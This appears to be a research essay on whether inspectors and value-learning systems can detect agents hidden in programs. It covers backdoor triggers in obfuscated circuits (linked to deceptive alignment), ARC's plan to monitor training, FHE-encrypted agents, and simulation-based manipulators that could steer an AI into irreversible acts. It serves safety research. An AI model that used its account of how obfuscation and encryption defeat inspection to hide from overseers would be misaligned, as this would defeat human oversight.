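The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no recognisable pattern. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 1/e (37%). Since V must accept every circuit that has the property, it will probably have to accept advice that only identifies the unchanged bits. It would then also accept many circuits that lack the property.

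If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" answer to an NP problem also has a short proof. Any circuit B with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks x, y and z, leaves them all unchanged if B(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z otherwise. This reversible circuit has property P exactly when B never outputs 1, so a reliable short proof of property P would also prove that B is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

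The conjecture is still open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a reply from March 2025, points out that refuting it would prove NP ≠ coNP and therefore P ≠ NP. The Alignment Research Center suspects that proving it may be impossible, because the standard axioms of mathematics probably can't rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. The reply also shows that, under an extra assumption, the 99% could be raised arbitrarily close to the highest possible share, though the verifier's running time might grow steeply. Its author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. Researchers at the center answered that the stronger version still seemed plausible and that they saw no particular reason to believe the extra assumption.

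Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards a version of the conjecture for neural networks. They worked out when a wide network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs, as a random function would. This requires the activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, to average zero when its input follows a standard bell curve. The common activation function tanh meets this condition, but ReLU, another common one, does so only with a constant subtracted. In the neural network version, the surprising property would be that no input in a given set produces an output whose entries are all negative. In their view, the conjecture being true would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and its being false would suggest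 that inscrutable circuits can be common.

Obfuscated programs are not obvious counterexamples to the conjecture, because the source code and the obfuscator's coin flips can serve as the advice. Obfuscation makes this advice hard to find, but the conjecture only requires that it exist. The same reasoning applies to the proposal by Canetti, Chamon and colleagues to build iO from random local changes to reversible circuits, the kind of circuit the conjecture describes.

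Such advice would have two further limits for an inspector looking for agents. First, on a row of a million squares, a policy that always heads for the food is also a huge coincidence among random policies, and an explanation of its success could equally describe a planner or the comparison rule. Second, somebody still has to find the explanation, which *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identified as the main technical risk in the Alignment Research Center's plan. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable below 50%. He gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

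### Watching the program being built

A detector can look for advice in a program's history. When Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, he allowed the architecture to lie in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. The seven-entry lookup table contains no planner, but its author may have filled it in by running one. A program that prints every possible table also prints the good ones, but someone has to do the work of picking one out.

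This is far too broad as a test for agents. The clock program also has an agent in its history, because a person wrote it and people are agents. The inspector would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the programmer started from a planner's source code, and would need records to answer it.

Records of how a program was made can defeat obfuscation. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proved in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* that if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient defender can reliably recognise the input that triggers a hidden change in an arbitrary polynomial-size circuit. In their construction, the altered program contains a secret key from which the attacker has removed the part that works on the trigger. A defender with the complete key could compute the correct output for any input and recognise the trigger by comparing that output with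 the program's. In a talk on the result, *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, Hilton (2024) concluded that a defender who could see how a model was constructed might avoid the problem, and recommended examining the training data and the model while it trains.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made this part of its plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a network's weights, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to note each new structure as training adds it, and to turn these notes into advice for a procedure that estimates how the network will behave.

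A complete record isn't always useful advice. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, is fully determined by the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed. A short program can contain all three, but running it means repeating the training, and the result is the same unexplained network. The Alignment Research Center suggests supplementing the short program with a series of longer programs that run faster. It doesn't yet have a nontrivial example of this kind that it fully understands. It has mostly set aside, for now, its work on recognising when a model produces a good result for the wrong reasons, because nobody has stated that goal as a precise conjecture.

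Records can also be false. Sahai and Waters used iO to build an encryption scheme in which the sender can invent coin flips that make a ciphertext look like an encryption of a different message. A programmer who used such a scheme could encrypt an agent and later present a convincing record of having encrypted a clock. The secret key would still expose the agent, and so would an inspector who had watched the encryption. But watching doesn't help if the programmer brings in a component that someone else obfuscated before the inspector arrived.

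### Admitting only some programs

An inspector who controls which programs may run can require a form in which an agent cannot be hidden, such as the ordered binary decision diagrams that Goldwasser and Rothblum used as an example. Reducing each diagram to its smallest equivalent turns the planner, the table and the comparison rule into identical files. The inspector can also read a dormant agent's password directly from its diagram.

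Requiring small diagrams rules out many useful functions. Bryant proved in 1991 that diagrams for multiplying two numbers grow exponentially with the number of digits. A program that had to multiply two large numbers would therefore be inadmissible, whether or not it contained an agent.

Another example is the decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input. Christiano and colleagues detect a trigger in such a tree by counting the tests applied before the input reaches an endpoint. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million reaches an endpoint at least 30 tests deep, so an input that does is suspicious. They also proved that efficient defence is possible for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. It is not known whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth, which are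 much more expressive than small decision trees.

An inspector could instead accept any program that comes with a machine-checkable proof of good behaviour. The programmer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the inspector only has to check it. But a proof needs a precise claim, and there is no agreed formal statement of "this program contains no agent".

A claim about function is easier to state. The programmer could prove, for instance, that an obfuscated program always gives the same output as a readable comparison rule. The obfuscated program could still contain the planner, which gives the same outputs. But the proof gives the inspector a harmless substitute, since anyone can run the readable rule instead.

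*Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) shows that deciding whether two circuits compute the same function is as hard as any problem in coNP, even for reversible circuits built from a single type of gate. Unless NP equals coNP, some equivalent pairs of programs have no short proof of equivalence in any proof system with an efficient checker. An inspector who demands such proofs would therefore reject some harmless programs, even when their authors are willing to cooperate.

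### Acting without detecting

An inspector can sometimes limit an agent's influence without knowing whether one is present. An agent under FHE can't detectably influence anything outside the encryption while nobody uses the key, which is the idea behind Christiano's encrypted box. For an ordinary program, the inspector can restrict the output. If a weather program may report only one of 50 whole-degree temperatures, each forecast carries at most 5.6 bits, and an agent can't hide messages in the decimal places. It can still change a forecast from 0 to 1 degree, which matters if a city salts its roads only when the forecast is 0 or below.

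A more thorough remedy is to rebuild the function from the program's behaviour and discard the code. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without detecting them. Its methods clean up machine-learning models that are accurate on most inputs but may misbehave on inputs an attacker has chosen.

Suppose the correct forecast is a linear function of 100 measurements, and the inspector wants the forecast for a particular set of measurements, x\*. The inspector can estimate it without running the program on x\*. They pick two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x\*, run the program on both, and extrapolate linearly from the two answers to x\*. Each input on its own is uniformly random, so the program is probably accurate on both. The inspector repeats this with new pairs and takes the median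 of the estimates. An agent that activates only on x\* will almost certainly stay inactive, and the number of runs doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

Extending the line magnifies errors. With n measurements, the basic method guarantees an answer within δ only if the program is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 100 measurements and a tolerance of one degree, the program must be accurate to within 0.0005 degrees. A malicious program can still steer the answer within the one-degree tolerance. An improved version prevents systematic steering if the errors in the real data are random and not malicious.

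Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for functions built from a few strong patterns, such as functions of only a handful of input bits. For the second kind, the inspector queries the program to find the patterns, then measures their strength again using independent data. The rebuilt function barely depends on which accurate program the inspector started with.

These methods need to know what kind of function produces the correct answers. For a function with no structure, querying the program helps no more than seeing random examples. If each of 2^20 inputs has an unrelated yes-or-no answer and the inspector has learned a quarter of them, guessing the rest gives an overall error rate of 37.5%. Learning another answer removes the error on that input only, and for 300-bit inputs nobody could learn a noticeable share of the answers. No method beats ordinary learning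 for every possible distribution of inputs.

Rebuilding also can't remove an agent's influence if that influence is part of the function. For example, a table copied from the planner sends the player to the same food by the same route. If the hidden agent is a person inside a world model, rebuilding the model's predictions discards the person without revealing anything about what they want.

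## How should a system that learns values treat agents it cannot find?

An idealised value-learning system gives a weight to every program that could have produced its observations, rather than relying on a single world model. It then gives a hidden agent only as much weight as the programs that contain it.

### What encryption costs

The standard way to set the weights is the Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n. Each extra bit halves the weight, so short programs start with a large advantage. The system discards programs that mispredict its observations and compares the weights of the rest.

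The following calculation is an illustration with invented sizes. One world model contains a readable agent whose program is 10,000 bits long. Another version of the model generates a key, encrypts the agent, runs it under FHE and decrypts its moves, so it makes the same predictions. This version needs two additions:

- Code for the encryption scheme, say 5,000 bits.
- Random numbers for the keys and ciphertexts. A pseudorandom generator can stretch a short seed into as many as the scheme needs. But guessing the seed should take about 2^λ attempts, so the seed needs at least λ unpredictable bits. Here λ is 128.

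The encrypted version is 5,128 bits longer, so it has 2^−5,128 times the weight of the readable one, or about 2 × 10^−1,544.

A shorter seed would take fewer bits, but a detector could guess it. A 30-bit seed allows only about a billion different keys, however long each key is. The detector can generate them all and check which one produces the right public key.

The 128 bits disappear when we add up the weights. Each of the 2^128 seeds gives a separate program, and all these programs make the same predictions. Their combined weight, relative to the readable version, is

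2^128 × 2^−5,128 = 2^−5,000.

The cancellation makes hidden agents more probable but no easier to find, because someone looking for the key still has 2^128 possibilities to try.

The Solomonoff prior ignores running time. Levin's complexity measure includes it by adding the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If FHE makes the whole model a million times slower, its complexity increases by only about 20 bits. A penalty proportional to running time would exclude FHE more reliably, but it would also exclude detailed simulations of physics.

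| Version of the model | Extra bits | Weight relative to the readable version |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted with one particular seed | 5,128 | 2^−5,128 |
| Encrypted, all seeds together | 5,000 | 2^−5,000 |
| Encrypted, all seeds together, with Levin's time penalty | 5,020 | 2^−5,020 |

These encrypted versions hide the agent only from someone who watches the ciphertexts. The program's text contains the seed and the agent's source code, so anyone who reads the text can find the agent. The program can hide the agent from that reader only if its text contains finished ciphertexts, which are much longer than the agent. Adding up the weights of all possible ciphertexts cancels only the random part of this extra length.

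The penalty can also be smaller than the table suggests. A world model that predicts people already describes goal-seeking behaviour, and perhaps encryption software, so it can reuse that code. If the model simulates a whole universe from simple laws, the inhabitants might invent encryption themselves, and the program then needs no extra code for the scheme. But the simulated history then includes a time before anyone was encrypted and the moment when somebody created the key, and an inspector with the full history can look for both.

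These figures show which parts of the penalty grow with the security parameter. They aren't estimates for real systems, because a trained neural network doesn't weight hypotheses by 2^−n.

### What observations can settle

An agent under FHE whose key nobody has can't noticeably affect any readable prediction. Let H be a world model without such an agent, and let H⁺ be the same model with an encrypted agent running alongside it. H⁺ needs 10,000 bits for the agent and 5,000 for the scheme, and the seeds cancel as before. After the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the ratio of their weights as

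(P(D | H⁺) / P(D | H)) × 2^−15,000.

If the system observes only things that the agent doesn't affect, both models give D the same probability, so the first factor is 1. The ratio starts at 2^−15,000 and doesn't change even after a thousand years of data, because the observations are not evidence for or against the hidden agent. This is also true of an unencrypted agent that has no effect on the observations.

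The result is different if the system sees the ciphertexts. Suppose the public key and the first ciphertexts take up a million bits. Describing them as random takes a million bits. Describing them as the output of this scheme, applied to this agent with this seed, takes 5,000 bits for the scheme, 10,000 for the agent and 128 for the seed, or 15,128 in total. The Solomonoff prior therefore gives the agent 2^984,872 times as much weight as random noise. If the programmer used coin flips instead of a seed, the description would have to include the flips, and the advantage would be smaller.

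Encryption doesn't hide an agent from the ideal system, which can try every program until it finds the one that fits. An efficient system can't find that program without breaking the encryption, so it misses an agent that the ideal system would find. Missing the agent is a mistake only if its values should have counted.

### Definitions that ignore computing cost

One answer is that a program either is running or isn't, regardless of what anyone can find out about it. Kosoy's bridge transform works this way. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different for different outputs of that program.

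In the formal definition, Γ is a set of complete lists of answers to the computations under consideration, and Φ is a set of possible physical histories. The system starts with beliefs about which lists go with which histories. The transform adds a third element, α, a set of lists that all fit the same history. Replacing the true list with any other list in α must give a combination that the system's beliefs still allow. A program counts as running if every list in α gives it the same output.

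With a genuine public key, each ciphertext fits only one plaintext, so an encrypted program counts as running. Other forms of encryption give different results:

- If someone encrypts with a random string in place of an LWE public key, the ciphertext barely depends on the output, and the program almost certainly doesn't need to be running.
- If someone stores the output under a one-time pad and destroys the pad, a model that describes only the present contains no trace of the output. But Φ can consist of whole histories, and a history that includes both the pad and the ciphertext does reveal it.

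The theory also does not count how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether the universe runs one copy of someone with a given input or 80. If a system that follows this theory has already found a person, missing an encrypted copy of that person makes no difference as long as both copies have had the same experiences. If their experiences differ, the theory treats them as separate.

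### The 2025 revision

Kosoy and Appel's original transform could never show that a program wasn't running, which restricted what a system could want. Kosoy explained to Filan that such a system resolves its uncertainty by assuming the worst. If it wanted a program not to run, it would always assume the program was running, whatever it did. Its preferences therefore had to satisfy a "monotonicity principle", under which additional running programs never make things worse, so it couldn't want to prevent someone from simulating a person in pain.

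In 2025 Kosoy replaced the original with the conservative bridge transform, which removes the monotonicity principle and lets a system conclude that a program isn't running. Roughly, the transform keeps only the cases in which α is as large as the system's beliefs allow, so no more computations count as running than necessary.

But the revision creates a problem for encrypted agents. For example, suppose a planner's next move is either 0 or 1, and a computer produces either c₀, which encrypts 0, or c₁, which encrypts 1. A system that knows this considers only two combinations possible, (0, c₀) and (1, c₁). When it sees c₁, it concludes that the move must be 1, and therefore that the planner is running.

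A system without the key may have no information about which ciphertext goes with which move. If its beliefs allow all four combinations, then c₁ is compatible with both moves, and α contains both. The original transform then leaves open whether the planner is running, while the conservative transform implies that it isn't.

The text that introduced the revision contains an even simpler case. If a system has no information about how computations relate to physics, then under the conservative transform it concludes with confidence that the two are unconnected. Learning the answer to a computation can then reverse this conclusion, whereas under the original transform more information never adds possibilities.

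An efficient system without the key is in much the same position as the uninformed one in the example. If it applies the revised transform to its own beliefs, it may treat its failure to decrypt as proof that nobody is there. A designer could avoid this by letting the system label a program "not running" only when it can establish from readable facts that the program is absent, and leaving the question open for ciphertexts. But then the system again can't be sure that it has prevented an encrypted person's suffering.

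### Definitions that require an efficient decoding

A definition that ignores how much computation decoding takes has to avoid finding agents where there are none. With a large enough table, one could match each state of a rock to a move by the planner and claim that the rock is playing the seven-square game. The bridge transform rules this out because the rock would look the same if the planner chose differently. Another remedy is to accept only decodings that someone could compute with realistic resources.

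Under FHE, whether an encrypted planner counts depends on how we read this requirement. If it means only that an efficient decoding exists, the planner counts, because decryption with the secret key built in is efficient. The definition also has to limit the decoder's length, since otherwise a decoder could contain its own planner and ignore the rock. A 128-bit seed plus a decryption routine might fit within that limit for a large agent, but not for one as small as the planner.

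The requirement could also mean that someone can efficiently find the decoding. In that case, an encrypted agent doesn't count unless somebody has the key. This makes an agent's existence depend on events that have no effect on it. If the only copy of the key were destroyed, the agent would stop counting, although its computation would continue unchanged. If someone discovered an efficient quantum attack on structured lattices, agents that had been running for years would begin to count.

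This reading is reasonable for assigning responsibility, since nobody can blame a system for overlooking someone it could not find. But it is a poor way to decide whose interests matter, because an advance in cryptanalysis could make a hidden person detectable without changing anything about that person.

### Taylor's argument about encrypted minds

Jessica Taylor's essay of October 2025, *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that physical facts don't efficiently determine an encrypted mind. The mind would know what it was experiencing, but without the key, no efficient procedure could work this out from the present state of the universe. Taylor assumes that an ordinary digital computer could be conscious. Encryption then adds another layer between the program and the hardware, and anyone who decrypts the output gets the results of an ordinary run. If a company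 encrypted simulated workers and later decrypted their work, Taylor would doubt any claim that no conscious thinking had produced it.

One reader asked why an observer who could understand a brain by building a causal model of it couldn't build the same model from the encrypted version. Taylor replied that encryption presumably makes the search for the right abstractions intractable. The security proof for FHE supports this answer.

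Another reader compared the encrypted mind to a rainbow. The physical state of the air and light fixes what an observer sees, even if nobody can efficiently compute the rainbow's appearance from the particles. Taylor doubted that ordinary appearances are hard to compute in the way an encrypted mind is. It is fairly easy to work out the present large-scale state of a turbulent fluid from its particles, though predicting its future is difficult. Taylor accepted that the same principles should apply to rainbows and encrypted minds, and considered encryption the clearer case.

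Taylor also discusses a possible exception, an observer who could see the whole history of the universe and might recover the key from the moment it was created. Taylor answers that a mind's present state shouldn't depend directly on the distant past, so the present state of the universe should be enough to determine it. A value-learning system may be better able to find the key than an observer in the present, because some world models simulate the past. But a model that has only learned to predict recent observations won't contain the key.

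On either view, a value-learning system can have a precise definition of whose values count and still be unable to apply it.

### Definitions that require influence

A system could instead count only agents that influence their surroundings. The tests by Kenton and colleagues and by MacDermott and colleagues fit this approach, since both check whether an agent's decisions affect measurable variables. An agent under FHE has no such effects while nobody uses the key, so the system would not count it.

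The same is true of an unencrypted agent on a computer with no output. We can call it an agent with no power or say it isn't an agent, and the choice doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the computer will do. But it matters a lot if the agent is a person, because a person with no influence on the outside world, such as a prisoner in a sealed room, still has interests. Kosoy similarly told Filan that people care about someone's suffering even when they can't see that person, and that a machine's goals should be able to cover such cases.

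A definition that requires agents to influence the system's predictions therefore suits a search for agents that could manipulate the system, because an agent can manipulate predictions only by affecting them. A definition that ignores how much computation detection takes is better for deciding whose values to follow. No efficient system can fully apply that definition, but it at least describes what the system is missing.

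### Missing a person

Kosoy's proposal for value learning, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), combines these approaches. For each hypothesis about the universe, the machine uses the bridge transform to find which programs are running, and a score for policies to find which of those programs are agents. It then looks for its "precursors", the agents that could have followed some policy under which the machine's code would never have run. The machine decides which precursors are human and acts on a combination of their utility functions.

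A person who has always been encrypted under FHE, with no key available, can't be a precursor, apart from negligible effects. If their choices noticeably changed the chance that somebody built the machine, the machine's existence would reveal something about those encrypted choices. PreDCA therefore ignores such people by design, even if the bridge transform counts them as running. It would still include an engineer who worked on the machine openly and was encrypted afterwards. It would exclude anyone whose existence depends on what the machine does, encrypted or not.

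Kosoy also suggested identifying the machine's user as the nearest precursor. The method measures how much information an agent's actions share with the machine's observations, and how much the machine's actions share with the agent's observations. Encryption would distort this measurement. If a hidden agent chooses between two moves at random and the machine sees the public key and an encryption of the choice, the choice and the observation share one bit of information, because only one move could have produced that ciphertext. An efficient estimate, however, would be about zero. An exact calculation could therefore make a hidden stranger seem close to the machine, but the requirement that the user be a precursor would still exclude the stranger.

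Some designers may want to include people who aren't precursors. Kosoy's physicalist theory allows this, because a system's goals can depend on any computation that the universe runs. Missing a hidden person would then be a serious error, and better detection couldn't correct it. No efficient procedure could learn the hidden person's values either, since any that did could also tell that person from a clock.

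The system can still use evidence from outside the ciphertexts. If company records suggest that 30% of a data centre's encrypted programs contain people, the system has a strong reason to keep the computers running, even though it can't identify the people or learn what else they want. But it shouldn't let unverified ciphertexts influence a vote. If each one counted as 0.3 of a person, someone could encrypt a million clock programs and claim to speak for 300,000 people. It would be safer to count a hidden person's wishes only if the key holder provides evidence, such as a zero-knowledge proof that the program passes an agreed test.

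### Missing a manipulator

The other error is to miss an agent that distorts the system's predictions. Kosoy describes how this could happen in a system that uses a simplicity prior. Intelligent beings in some hypothetical universe run simulations of the system's surroundings. The system doesn't know whether it is in the real world or a simulation, and the beings design the simulations so that being in one is the simpler hypothesis. Once the system believes this, they can change the simulation at a carefully chosen moment to induce the system to do something irreversible that serves their goals.

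A hypothesis has to specify both the laws of physics and the rules that translate the physical world into the machine's observations. The simulation can look simpler because its translation rules may be shorter. If these rules take 3,000 bits in the real world and 1,800 in the simulation, and the hypotheses are otherwise equally long, the simulation receives 2^1,200 times as much weight. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows which hypothesis would be shorter.

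A record of good predictions doesn't protect the machine, because data can't favour either hypothesis as long as the simulation matches the real world. A test of average accuracy won't help much either, because the manipulator may need only one error at the right time.

To guard against false hypotheses that the machine is in a simulation, PreDCA discards any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. The beings who run a simulation are precursors of the simulated machine, because they could have chosen not to run it. If PreDCA missed them, it would not discard the hypothesis, and the machine would accept a false picture of the world. That would be a much more serious failure than missing an encrypted person.

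Encryption gives manipulators only limited help against this test. A manipulator under FHE can't change a prediction until its moves are decrypted, so the program has to contain a key or an obfuscated decryption routine. If the program's text contains the hidden manipulator from the start, the disguise also lowers the program's prior weight. With the invented numbers above, a disguise that adds 5,000 bits outweighs the 1,200-bit advantage, leaving the hidden manipulator with 2^−3,800 times the weight of the honest hypothesis. A filter that removed only readable manipulators would then be enough.

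Beings who invent encryption inside their own simulated universe avoid this penalty, so the filter would have to find them earlier in their history, before they hid anything. Cryptography doesn't hide them at that stage, but recognising agents in the raw physics of an unfamiliar universe could still be extremely difficult. Kosoy listed the lack of a concrete plan for a good enough classifier among the main weaknesses of PreDCA.

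Another defence is to change how the machine describes the world. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a towel thrown over an AI's camera. If hypotheses describe only the AI's observations, it takes very few extra bits to specify that the laws of physics change when every pixel turns black, so a dormant manipulator could use such an event as a trigger. If hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside, the same rule takes many more bits because it has to single out one camera among all physical objects. The machine then locates itself in the universe by looking for its own running code. It no longer needs separate translation rules, so the simulation loses the advantage it gained from having simpler ones.

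Kosoy later conjectured that PreDCA might be safe even without the filter. If a simulation is detailed enough to deceive the machine indefinitely, it must contain a detailed simulation of the user. The user should then find the simulation hypothesis about as plausible as the machine does, and the machine would still act for the right person. Kosoy presented this as an informal argument that would need a theorem, and noted that a simulation might contain only a rough copy of the user.

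The other value-learning proposals are vulnerable to the two errors in different ways. *Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a system that learns the values of a single operator, so missing a hidden stranger doesn't affect what it learns. The system could still fail if a manipulator inside the world model imitated the operator or distorted the predicted results of actions. Hibbard's proposal relies on specifications that its designers supply, and a person who exists only as ciphertext would probably match none of them. Its separate learning stage prevents a manipulator from acting while the model trains, but the later stage uses the same model to choose actions.
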